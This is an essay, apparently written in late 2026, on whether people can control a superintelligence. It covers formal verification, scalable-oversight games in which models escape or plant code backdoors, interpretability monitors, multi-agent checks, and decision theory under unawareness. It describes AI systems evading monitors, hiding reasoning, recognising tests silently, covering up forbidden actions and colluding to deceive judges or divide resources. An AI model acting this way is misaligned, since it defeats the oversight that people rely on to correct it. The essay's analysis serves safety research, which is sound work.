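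The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 was also hard to find and easy to check. In 2022, Fortnow thought it would be a long time before an AI could even fill in the details of his proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits he didn't imagine that AI would be finding proofs itself within five years, and he has given up predicting what it will prove next. Yet he accepted the refutation within days without checking it himself. OpenAI's proof had passed Lean's checks, and two researchers had posted simpler versions.

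Lean's checker is a small program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. It applies the same rules whether the proof comes from a student or from a superintelligence that wants to deceive people. The checker could contain a bug, but people can examine a small program closely and compare its results with those of a second checker. People also have to read the statement the checker confirmed. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker result than the company's paper does, though it is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

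### Which feared outcomes people can check for

People can check for a feared outcome in this way only if they can state it exactly and give the checker all the relevant information. Some software failures meet both conditions. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Such proofs used to take experts years of work.

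Other failures break rules that nobody wrote down. For example, an online shop's software may let customers use the same voucher twice without crashing or producing an error message. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) of the company Runtime Verification discuss an engineer who had Claude translate a software toolkit into formal language and got 16 sets of fixes. They agree that the bugs were real, but add that finding bugs doesn't show that the remaining code is correct. A proof covers only the model and the specification that somebody chose, and as proofs get easier to produce, choosing these well becomes the main difficulty.

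| Feared outcome | What a checker needs | Can people check beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem is false | The statement and a proof | Yes |
| A program writes outside its own memory | The code and a model of the processor | Often |
| A program breaks an unwritten rule | The same, plus the rule | Only once somebody states the rule |
| A new drug kills its users | A model of the human body | Only in part, through trials |
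| A plan leads to human extinction | A model of everything the plan could affect | No |

Extinction is easy to define, but a checker would have to rule it out in advance by predicting a plan's effects, because nobody would be left to act afterward. People could instead restrict a superintelligence to questions whose answers a machine can check, and discard everything else it wrote. That would remove many opportunities for deception, but also most of the reasons for building such a system. Some correct answers would still be unsafe to use. A valid proof that a particular code is easy to break, for example, would help criminals as much as anyone else.

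### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) hope to extend this kind of assurance to systems that act in the world. They define a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative guarantee based on three components. A world model describes how the system and its surroundings behave, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, for example by proving it or by putting an upper limit on the probability of failure.

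An AI that controls the gates of a dam shows how the components fit together. The specification is that the water must never rise above 50 metres. In the world model, rain and rivers raise the water by at most 0.3 metres an hour, and fully open gates lower it by 0.4 metres an hour. Each hour the AI proposes a setting for the gates, and the verifier calculates the highest level this could lead to. If that is above 50 metres, the verifier opens the gates fully instead. At 49.6 metres the AI may keep the gates shut, because the water can't rise past 49.9 metres in the next hour. At 49.8 metres it may not, because the water could reach 50.1. Fully opening the gates always lowers the water by at least 0.1 metres an hour, so the verifier always has a safe option and doesn't have to predict the weather or the AI's choices.

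Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, but not the whole world. Where feasible, it must also err on the side of caution. For the dam, this means assuming the heaviest possible rain.

The main objection is that the guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. If the model leaves out landslides, one could raise the reservoir by two metres in an hour, and the dam would overflow even though the proof was valid. Engineers who anticipated this could allow for one such landslide by keeping the water at or below 48 metres, but they would give up two metres of storage.

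Even a small doubt about the world model can outweigh a very strong proof. If a verifier shows that the chance of disaster is at most one in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is badly wrong, the real risk could be as high as about 1 per cent. If the risk would have been 10 per cent without the verifier, that is still a large reduction. But people may believe the figure of one in a million and take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

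A superintelligence would make the world model much harder to write. The dam's model covers only water, so it leaves out the possibility that the AI persuades an engineer to disconnect the verifier. A model for a superintelligence would have to include people, computers and living things, along with options that people have no concepts for. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn their own world models in a form that people can analyse formally, so that errors can be measured and corrected. But Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that accurate predictions are not enough to make a model safe. Errors can also come from observations, memory, planning or feedback, and can persist when the model updates. A system that searches for high-scoring plans may also favour the rare cases where the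 model is wrong, because a bad plan can score highly there.

Guarantees of this kind therefore seem most promising for narrow tasks in well-understood settings. People might still use them to protect important targets from a superintelligence, for example by proving that the software running a power station has no flaw of a certain type. Such a proof would remove some ways of causing a disaster without requiring a model of the superintelligence.

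### How well weaker systems supervise stronger ones

Most of the work people want from AI has no formal specification, so somebody has to judge it. Researchers studying scalable oversight look for ways a weaker system can reliably supervise a stronger one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several, including debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, and self-critique, in which a model looks for faults in its own work.

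Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how such supervision changes with the gap in ability between supervisor and supervised. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini".

- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which of the players is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is defending the correct answer.
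- In Backdoor Code, Houdini adds a hidden flaw to a program, which must still pass its usual tests, and the Guard inspects it.
- In Wargames, an AI at an invented company tries to escape during five simulated months while a monitor tries to prevent it. A third model narrates and decides who succeeded.

The researchers gave each model one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. They compared both with the model's general ability rating from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then fitted lines to the ratings and estimated how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini's general rating were 400 points higher than the Guard's.

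| Game | Estimated success of oversight | Effect of greater general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | Both sides improve, Guards faster |
| Debate | 51.7% | Judges improve, debaters hardly change |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly change |

Debate has the highest success rate, at 51.7 per cent, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. Guessing would not help as much in the other games. A gap of 400 points is also not very large, since a chess player that far behind still has an expected score of about 9 per cent. A superintelligence could be much further ahead of its overseers, and success in the four games generally falls as the gap widens.

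A trusted model can supervise a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next, so that no model has to supervise a much stronger one directly. This makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of four steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 66 per cent of the time. Engels and colleagues find that such chains can help a great deal in games that favour Guards, but that a single step does best when Houdinis have the advantage even at equal general ability. The estimates already assume that people use the best number of steps.

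Some of the detailed results are more encouraging. More capable models were not much better at escaping in Wargames, although they were better at preventing escapes. In Backdoor Code, they succeeded more often mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those from weaker models. But the backdoors were simpler than real attacks, and often obvious to human readers. The models also deceived because they were instructed to, and writing about an escape is very different from carrying one out.

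The design of the contest therefore matters as well as how clever the Guard is, and so does how often people have to run it. If each new system has a chance p of escaping control and developers introduce one every τ years, the chance that people are still in control after t years is (1 − p)^(t/τ). With one new system a year and p at 10 per cent, that chance falls below one half after about 6.6 years. If better oversight reduces p to 1 per cent, that takes about 69 years. Introducing new systems half as often would double either figure, as long as p stayed the same.

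### Partial views of the inside

An overseer who sees only a system's answers depends on what the system reveals. Interpretability research tries to find out what is happening inside the system. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text looks more achievable.

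Lindsey also gives more urgent reasons for the change. Developers often watch for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes down, but newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than its predecessors, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. AI systems have also attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic now runs monitors based on its partial tools, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

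One such tool is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two copies of a language model. The first turns the model's activations into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

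The training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful, so a description could help the second copy and still mislead a human reader. The researchers therefore checked their findings by other methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) explains why such checks matter. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people, and a standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to human emotions. Several interpretability methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing because their numbers are random. The paper recommends testing each explanation against specific alternatives.

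Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change of direction, as Smith and colleagues described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Cammarata is more ambitious, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. In an old image-recognition network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense, but after some ordinary improvements to the design, 99 to 100 per cent did. He calls this a working hypothesis. Even if he is right, researchers would need to know much more than what each neuron responds to before they could tell what a superintelligence intends.

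An imperfect tool can still make it more likely that a dangerous plan is caught, if it catches some that other monitors miss. If people reading a model's answers miss 20 per cent of dangerous plans, and a monitor of its activations misses half, together they miss only 10 per cent, provided their mistakes are independent. The improvement is smaller if the plans that fool the readers also tend to fool the monitor, and a superintelligence that knew about both checks would look for plans that fool both.

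### An arena of differing AIs

In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues argue that nobody can fully align or control a sufficiently general AI. They propose instead having many AI systems with different values keep one another in check, an idea close to Goertzel's community of AIs. They call these deliberate differences "neurodivergence". The senior author is Hector Zenil of King's College London.

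Their argument against full alignment begins with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Any consistent formal system that can express enough arithmetic contains true statements that it can't prove. They infer that a general AI will face questions its own rules can't settle and will behave unpredictably when it does. Adding a controller doesn't help, because the controller is another formal system with the same weakness.

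*Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI* adds a proof based on the halting problem. In the proof, an AI agent runs some program M. If M stops, the agent gives the same answer from then on, but if M runs forever, the agent keeps changing its answer. Anyone who could always tell whether an agent's answers would settle could therefore solve the halting problem.

This proof is sound, but whether an agent settles down doesn't determine whether it is safe. An agent that always recommends poisoning the water supply has settled down, while one that alternates forever between "hello" and "good morning" has not. Like the results based on Rice's theorem, the proof rules out a test that works for every agent, but it doesn't show that every agent is misaligned. The supplement also concludes that steering an AI is "equally impossible", which, if true, would rule out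 the paper's own proposal. But neither this proof nor the other impossibility results rule out steering.

The supplement then argues that using more agents is safer, because if the agents are independent and have unrelated goals, the chance that all of them become harmful falls exponentially as their number grows. The table assumes that each agent has a 20 per cent chance of becoming harmful. In the last column, half of that chance comes from a flaw that all the agents share, such as a mistake in their common training data.

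| Number of agents | All harmful, if independent | At least one harmful, if independent | All harmful, with a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 36% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 67% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 89% | 10% |

Adding agents makes it more likely that at least one is harmful. This is acceptable if the others can stop it, but not if a single agent can release a virus before they react. If there is a 10 per cent chance that all agents share a flaw that makes them harmful, the chance that all are harmful stays at 10 per cent or more, however many are added. Today's language models learn from much of the same text, so some shared flaws seem likely.

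### What the debates measured

The researchers ran ten ethical debates with two groups of models. One group, which they called proprietary, included ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok and Meta's LLaMA. The other consisted of smaller open models. Some models had to put human interests first, while others had to balance the environment against the economy or maximise efficiency. In one question, the researchers asked for the most effective way to stop the exploitation of nature, even if this meant radical changes to civilisation.

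In each debate, "red agents" tried to disrupt any emerging agreement with provocative arguments. A human expert in AI ethics played this role in the proprietary group, and two open models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, played it in the open group. The models took turns, and the red agents intervened 30, 50 and 70 per cent of the way through. A debate ended after 50 comments, three repetitive turns in a row or 45 minutes. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues analysed 1,029 comments in all.

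They tracked each model with an opinion stability index that combined three measurements of the model's comments. One program turned the meaning of each comment into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that similar comments had similar numbers. A second scored the comment's emotional tone from −1 to 1, and a third estimated how complex the text was. They counted a sharp fall in the index as a change of opinion. Two other scores estimated how much a red agent had influenced other models, one immediately after it commented and the other after a delay.

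The proprietary models rarely changed their opinions by this measure. They kept to a few themes and returned to a positive tone after interruptions. The open models changed their opinions much more often, and their discussions spread over more than 12 clusters of ideas. LLaMA was the most susceptible to the human's influence. The red agents influenced most of the other open models, especially openchat, and sometimes pushed them towards riskier positions on subjects such as euthanasia.

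Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues argue that safety training keeps the proprietary models stable but makes them less adaptable, whereas open models form a more varied and more resilient group. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) adds that the commercial models' rigidity made them harder to correct once they were off course.

The experiment supports only part of this. The red agents mostly tried to push models towards extreme positions, which doesn't show how easily anyone could correct a harmful model. A model that accepts every argument may follow a good correction and then the next bad suggestion. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that the main danger from AI is misuse by people, and easily influenced models are presumably easier to misuse. They acknowledge that open models need more governance for this reason.

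The comparison between the groups is also hard to interpret, because one faced a human and the other faced AI models, and that difference may matter a lot. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reported that human and AI interventions had different effects. Openness may not explain the results either, because the open models were generally weaker and Meta lets people download LLaMA. The index could also mislead, since it might record a change of opinion when a small model that never held an opinion lost track of the subject or changed its tone.

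The study gives reasonable evidence that some models can change what others write without a central controller. It doesn't show that the more varied group was safer, because the researchers didn't measure how often either group prevented harm.

### From today's debates to superintelligence

This is evidence about superintelligences only if they remain open to influence. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) found that agents built on language models typically respond much more strongly than people do to small changes in how a choice is presented. Some of these nudges led to better decisions and others to worse ones. But the most advanced reasoning models were less sensitive, though at a substantial cost. If this trend continues, the influence seen in small open models may fade as systems improve. A superintelligence might change its mind only when given good evidence,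 and even then it would have no reason to change its goals.

The models in the debates also had nothing to gain or lose. Superintelligences with different goals might compete for real resources, and they might do better by making a deal than by restraining each other. Suppose two of them each control 40 per cent of the world's resources, people control the other 20 per cent, and neither has a goal that involves people. If they fight and destroy 30 per cent of the total, they end up with an average of 25 per cent each. If they leave everything as it is, they keep 40 per cent each. If they take the people's share and divide it equally, they get 50 per cent each, so both would prefer this deal even if they agreed about nothing else.

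Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues suggest that when agents diverge, people will find AI allies to help them stop a harmful system. The undecidability result doesn't guarantee this. Even if no general procedure can tell whether agents will converge, they might still converge on something that leaves people out.

Several things could prevent such a deal. One of the systems might value people for their own sake, and so lose something by abandoning them. The systems might not trust each other to keep the agreement, although superintelligences might be much better than people at making binding agreements, perhaps by inspecting each other's code. People could also reward a system for exposing the plan, but the reward would have to be more than the 10 per cent of the world's resources that the system would gain by taking part. The offer would work only if the system believed people would be able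 to deliver the reward, and if people could still stop the other system once they knew about the plan.

Collusion could also undermine oversight long before anyone divided up the world. Debate relies on each side having a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge, but they didn't test this. Using models from different developers and preventing them from communicating outside the debate should make coordination harder, but two systems that reason alike might still settle on the same deception without communicating.

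Rivalry is most useful when one system can point to something people can check. In a dispute over an argument with 10,000 steps, the defender can state what the first half should establish, and the critic can identify which half contains the error. Repeating this about 14 times leaves a single step for people to examine. A false argument then survives only if no critic points out the error, so each additional independent critic helps. A dispute about what a plan will do to the world in ten years may have no single step that settles it, and people then have to decide which system to believe.

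People could also test for collusion by mixing in questions whose answers they already know. If 5 per cent of debates were such tests and two colluding systems lied in every debate, people would have a 92 per cent chance of catching them within 50 debates. But this works only if the systems cannot tell which debates are tests, and Claude Opus 4.6 already sometimes recognised a test without saying so.

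## Knowing which changes lead away from the feared outcome

To steer a superintelligence away from a feared outcome, people have to know whether a change makes that outcome more or less likely, as well as by how much. A gamekeeper who got the direction wrong would do more harm than one who did nothing, but would discover the mistake at the next count of the animals. Nobody could correct a mistake after human extinction, so people have to judge the direction beforehand.

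Researchers disagree about whether several interventions would make the feared outcome more or less likely, and *Should you go with your best guess?* collects examples. Dai has suggested that research on AI control, which tries to keep systems from doing harm even if their aims are bad, could speed up the AI race more than it helps alignment. Soares has argued that work that advances both alignment and AI capabilities can still raise the risk if alignment mainly needs many years of sequential research.

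### Aiming only to avoid the worst

In *Suffering-focused AI safety* (2016), Lukas Gloor recommends identifying the futures people least want and steering around them, instead of putting all their effort into reaching one good future. He calls such measures "fail-safe". The emergency brakes on a lift are fail-safe in this sense, since they stop the fall if the cable snaps. Gloor is most concerned about futures with vast amounts of suffering, and thinks avoiding these might be much easier than getting everything right.

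The chance of the worst outcome is the chance that control fails multiplied by the chance that a failure leads to that outcome. If control fails half the time and 2 per cent of failures lead to the worst outcome, the total risk is 1 per cent. A fail-safe measure that halves the 2 per cent also halves the total risk, even if control becomes no more reliable. The measure doesn't help someone whose only concern is extinction, and designers still have to know which kinds of failure are the worst.

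Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* similarly recommends choosing a system design that is many errors away from any design that would cause an outcome worse than everyone's death. Arbital calls the risk of such an outcome hyperexistential. If engineers managed to write everything people value into a system's goal, a single flipped sign would make the system pursue whatever people hate most, whereas the same error in a system that only designs bridges would make it design bad bridges.

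*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., OpenAI, 2019) describes a flipped sign that occurred in practice, when a bug reversed a language model's reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the penalty for drifting away from ordinary text, and the model kept writing fluently. It learned to produce the sexually explicit text that human raters were told to score lowest. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

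This bug also shows that counting the errors between a design and disaster can mislead. If each error has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring and the errors are independent, a design three errors away from disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching it. If one bug can cause all three errors, the chance could be as high as one in a thousand.

Language models are harder to keep separate from human values, because learning to predict human writing teaches them what people want and what they dread. Designers can still avoid building a model to maximise those values, but they then give up much of the good that a model devoted to them might do.

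### Diverting a threat

A system that cares about people is also vulnerable to rivals who threaten to harm them. Tobias Baumann proposes a defence in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018). Before any threat arises, designers give the system an extra goal about something that doesn't matter, such as preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere of one exact size. Rivals can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening people, and nobody gets hurt if they carry out the threat.

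Suppose an AI system protects a town, and a rival system demands resources worth 10. The rival threatens to poison the reservoir, in which case the town would lose 100 and the rival 1. The town's designers could make their system treat the melting of a worthless statue as exactly as bad as the poisoning of the reservoir. If the rival would also lose 1 by melting the statue, it can make the same demand by threatening to melt it.

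| The town's system | Threat to the reservoir | Threat to the statue |
|---|---|---|
| Pays | town −10, rival +10 | town −10, rival +10 |
| Refuses, and the rival carries out the threat | town −100, rival −1 | town 0, rival −1 |

Whether the system pays or refuses, the rival does equally well with either target, and the town does at least as well when the target is the statue. If the system refuses one time in five, making the statue the target reduces the town's expected loss from 28 to 8. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), call this kind of change a safe Pareto improvement. It leaves nobody worse off, however the bargaining would have gone, so people don't have to predict how two superintelligences would bargain.

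Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the systems will bargain the same way in two situations that differ only in their labels. If the town's system instead refused more often when only the statue was at stake, the rival would do better to threaten the reservoir. The rival also needs a reason to switch, so the designers might make the statue slightly easier to attack. But that could encourage more threats, and the town would lose 32 on average from four threats against the statue, more than from one against the reservoir. A superintelligence might also examine its own goals and drop the one about the statue. The method also doesn't work against a rival that wants to hurt people for its own sake.

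### Near misses

A near miss is an attempt at steering that almost succeeds but leads to a worse outcome than complete failure. Brian Tomasik discusses this danger in *Astronomical suffering from slightly misaligned artificial intelligence* (2018). A superintelligence that didn't care about people might kill them all and have no further interest in minds like theirs. One that almost shared human values might instead keep people alive and subject them to its mistaken values indefinitely. For example, it might value the number of living people but not how they feel, and keep billions alive in misery.

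Suppose a lever cuts the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points but raises the risk of something worse by 0.1 points. Let an acceptable future count as 0, extinction as −1 and the worse outcome as −k. The lever then changes the expected value by

0.10 − 0.001k.

The lever does net harm if k is greater than 100, that is, if the second outcome is more than 100 times as bad as extinction. People who see extinction as the loss of every future generation may think nothing could be that bad. Tomasik gives suffering much more weight, and people who share his view might put k far above 100. The threshold also depends on risks too small for anyone to measure. If the lever raised the second risk by only 0.01 points, it would do net harm only if k were greater than 1,000.

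Near misses also mean more effort doesn't always make things safer. In the invented figures below, a moderate effort to teach a system human values often gets them slightly wrong, while a thorough one usually gets them right. The last two columns give the expected harm, counting extinction as 1.

| Effort | Extinction | Near miss | Harm if k = 10 | Harm if k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.1% | 0.91 | 1.00 |
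| Moderate | 60% | 1% | 0.70 | 1.60 |
| Thorough | 20% | 0.2% | 0.22 | 0.40 |

If a near miss is 10 times as bad as extinction, every increase in effort helps. If it is 100 times as bad, a moderate effort is worse than none, although a thorough effort is still the best choice. People can't be sure they will complete a thorough effort, so someone who accepts the higher figure has a reason to hesitate before starting.

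This objection applies most strongly to methods for giving a system human values. It is weaker against methods that help people stop a system whatever its aims, because these could end a near miss as well as prevent extinction. In this respect, then, preserving people's ability to correct a system seems safer than trying to give it the right values once and for all.

### Consequences nobody has thought of

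In the near-miss calculation, people at least know which outcomes to compare. Unawareness means not having thought of some possible consequences of one's actions. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that unawareness undermines nearly all attempts to improve the distant future. He addresses people who want to do the most good for everyone, however far away in space or time.

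Such people haven't thought of some outcomes at all, and they describe the others too vaguely to evaluate. For example, "a misaligned superintelligence takes over" covers a future in which it turns everything into paperclips and one in which it leaves people 1 per cent of the reachable universe. One person might consider the first future four times as likely as the second, another might think the reverse, and DiGiovanni sees no good reason to prefer either estimate. If the first future is worth 0 and the second 1, the takeover has an expected value of 0.2 on one estimate and 0.8 on the other.

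He therefore represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability distributions, an approach called imprecise probability. Each distribution gives an action a different expected value. Under the maximality rule, one action is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set.

DiGiovanni applies this to working on AI control. He considers futures run by AI systems that have taken power from people, by relatively benevolent people, by relatively malevolent people, and a catch-all for everything else. In one calculation, the work lowers the chance of an AI takeover by 2 percentage points. Of these, 1 point goes to benevolent people, 0.1 to malevolent people and 0.9 to the catch-all. If the four futures are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0, the net effect is

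−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 − 0.001 × 0.2 + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058.

If the benevolent future is worth only 0.2, the same work has a net effect of −0.0122. He gives two more pairs of cases in which the sign flips.

| What changes | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a future run by benevolent people | 2.0, net effect +0.0058 | 0.2, net effect −0.0122 |
| Effect on the chance of AI takeover | falls by 0.5 points, net effect +0.0005 | rises by 0.5 points, net effect −0.0045 |
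| Where the probability taken from AI takeover goes | all to benevolent people, net effect +0.0010 | mostly to the catch-all, net effect −0.0003 |

DiGiovanni admits he made the numbers up. He argues that people have no grounds for ranges narrow enough to rule out either positive or negative values, so they should suspend judgment about whether the work does good.

Suspending judgment is different from thinking the effects balance exactly, because if they did, the smallest extra reason would be enough to decide. *Should you go with your best guess?* illustrates this with a pause in AI development. A pause might give safety research and institutions time to catch up, but it might also come too early to help, or allow less careful developers to catch up. Suppose someone can't tell which effects are stronger, and then learns that an open letter supporting a pause has gone from 34,000 signatures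 to 40,000. The extra signatures are some evidence in favour of a pause, but not enough to settle whether it would help overall.

Only part of this argument bears on steering away from extinction. The first pair of cases is about whether preventing an AI takeover is good for the universe as a whole. People who want to prevent extinction for the sake of those who would die don't need to answer that. In a later summary, *Cluelessness* (2026), DiGiovanni himself says that the argument leaves other moral reasons, such as compassion, intact.

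The second pair does threaten steering, because control work could make a takeover more likely. DiGiovanni's range for its effect runs from a 2-point fall in the chance of a takeover to a 1-point rise, which could happen if, for instance, AI companies became complacent or the research sped up AI's capabilities. The third pair illustrates how an intervention can replace one feared outcome with another, such as a war with new weapons.

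### Whether to go with a best guess

Some critics reply that unforeseen effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out. DiGiovanni answers that the next discovery would end this balance. If campaigners for the welfare of digital minds learn that public sympathy could help misaligned AI systems take over, they should also change their expectations about what else they have missed, but nobody knows by how much. People may also notice some possibilities more easily than others, such as those that make their own projects look good.

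This is a good reason not to assume an exact balance, but it doesn't show that a rough balance is a worse starting point than any other, and people who have to choose need some starting point. DiGiovanni would reply that they can choose for other reasons, such as honesty or duties to people alive now, without claiming to know the total effect.

Other critics say the argument would also undermine everyday decisions, since people overlook possibilities there too. DiGiovanni replies that people understand everyday matters much better and have a record of success with them. In his view, people should stop comparing two actions when the result depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, objects that it is unclear which comparisons this rules out. A person would be justified in not pressing a button guaranteed to have catastrophic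 consequences overall. Preventing extinction is probably harder to judge than pressing that button but easier to judge than improving the whole universe, so whether a comparison is justified may depend on the intervention.

In August 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion site about doing good as effectively as possible, held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument, which drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected that under the maximality rule a single distribution that ranks the actions differently can block a verdict. He proposed that one action can be better than another to a degree. His example formula for this degree divides the difference between the midpoints of the two actions' ranges by the sum of the ranges' half-widths.

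Suppose a lever's effect ranges from lowering the risk of disaster by 10 points to raising it by 0.1. Under maximality, the lever is no better than doing nothing. Vinding's formula, with doing nothing set at zero, gives the lever a score of 4.95/5.05, or about 0.98 out of 1. The formula gives a weaker score in favour of control work, 0.5/1.5 or about 0.33, when applied to DiGiovanni's range for that work's effect on the chance of a takeover.

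The second score is fragile, because it falls to zero if the work might raise the chance by 2 points instead of 1. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, doubted that people could say where such ranges end. He also criticised the formula because adding the same consequences to both options can change which one it favours. Still, the first example shows why maximality is hard to accept as the whole truth, since a small chance of slight harm shouldn't make a large likely benefit irrelevant.

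Elliott Thornley won first place with an argument that accepts imprecise probabilities. Suppose two probability distributions are reasonable. Lever A lowers the risk by 10 points under the first and not at all under the second, while lever B does the reverse. Lever C lowers it by 4 points under both. No lever beats another under both distributions, but tossing a coin between A and B lowers the expected risk by 5 points under both, so people have a reason to prefer the toss to C.

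This can rule out some options, but Clifton pointed out that an action can be best under one distribution and terrible under another. The judges, including DiGiovanni, said the essays had not significantly changed their minds.

### Trying a lever before relying on it

People can also look for actions they can test and undo. Suppose a lever either lowers the risk of disaster by 5 points or raises it by 5, and reasonable estimates of the chance that it helps run from 40 to 60 per cent. Depending on the estimate, using it could raise the expected risk by up to 1 point or lower it by up to 1 point. Suppose people can first run a harmless trial that identifies the direction correctly 80 per cent of the time, and they go ahead only if the result is good. The expected risk then falls by between 1 and 2 points across the whole range of estimates, which gives people a clear reason to act even though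 the original estimates disagreed.

The calculation depends on the trial's accuracy. If the trial might be no better than a coin toss, the range spans zero again. We may learn little about a superintelligence from trials on current models, and some effects of training have reversed from one stage to the next. Gathering information can also have side effects. *Should you go with your best guess?* mentions that published research on a pause might inspire people to push for a worse version of it.

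DiGiovanni adds a more technical objection. Further thought might lead people to an action that is clearly better than doing nothing, but not clearly better than what they would otherwise have done. Under his rule, they would have no reason to do the extra thinking. This could happen, but it doesn't show that checking is usually pointless. People can improve their chances by choosing changes whose effects appear early and on a small scale, while they can still undo those changes. For example, it is easier to repeal a rule requiring companies to report dangerous incidents than to change a superintelligence's goal.

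### The prediction problem

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a different doubt in *Pessimism about AI Safety*. They define the prediction problem as finding a method for determining whether running an AI system will lead to acceptable outcomes. They consider this problem more fundamental than alignment, because people can't know that a system is aligned without predicting what it will tend to bring about.

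In chess, knowing a system's goal avoids the problem, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that people have no independent way to learn the goals of a trained system. A robot trained to find a red square in a maze might instead have learned a preference for red floors, and if it later got some red paint, it might start painting the ground.

They suspect the problem contains a paradox. Intelligence makes a system harder to predict, so a system that a simple method could predict might not be very intelligent. They state this as an argument with two premises and a conclusion.

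1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty before deliberating.
2. If a method existed for predicting whether a sufficiently intelligent system would be safe, the system could use it to predict its own deliberation with certainty.
3. Therefore no such method exists.

The second premise assumes that the method is simpler than the system. If the method isn't simpler, the system might be unable to run it, but the method might then be intelligent enough to need checking itself.

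The argument is flawed because an AI can predict a limit on its decision without predicting the decision itself. The AI in the dam example may not know which setting it will propose, but it can know that the verifier will block any dangerous one. It can be certain of this without cutting its deliberation short, provided the world model is right and the verifier stays in place.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also concede that their argument doesn't apply to predictions that are merely probable. A person can be fairly confident of not having ice cream for dinner without thinking about it in detail. They want any such prediction about AI to come with a provable margin of error. They cite Conant and Ashby's theorem as a further obstacle, but it establishes much less than they assume.

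Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore challenge guarantees, while DiGiovanni challenges the rough probabilities people would use instead. Someone who fully accepted both arguments would have little basis for choosing any intervention. Yet Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who decline to put a probability on catastrophe, still say their argument is a reason to think one more likely, and they expect restrictions on AI research to reduce the risk greatly. They also recognise that stricter rules give people more reason to evade them. Restrictions are interventions too, so their supporters also have to judge whether they raise or lower the risk.

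## Whether control must be secured before building

The simplest restriction on AI research would forbid building a superintelligence until people know how to control it. Supporters can accept that training, monitoring and off-switches improve the odds, but they argue that this isn't enough, because people would find out whether their methods work only by risking everyone's life.

### The first attempt

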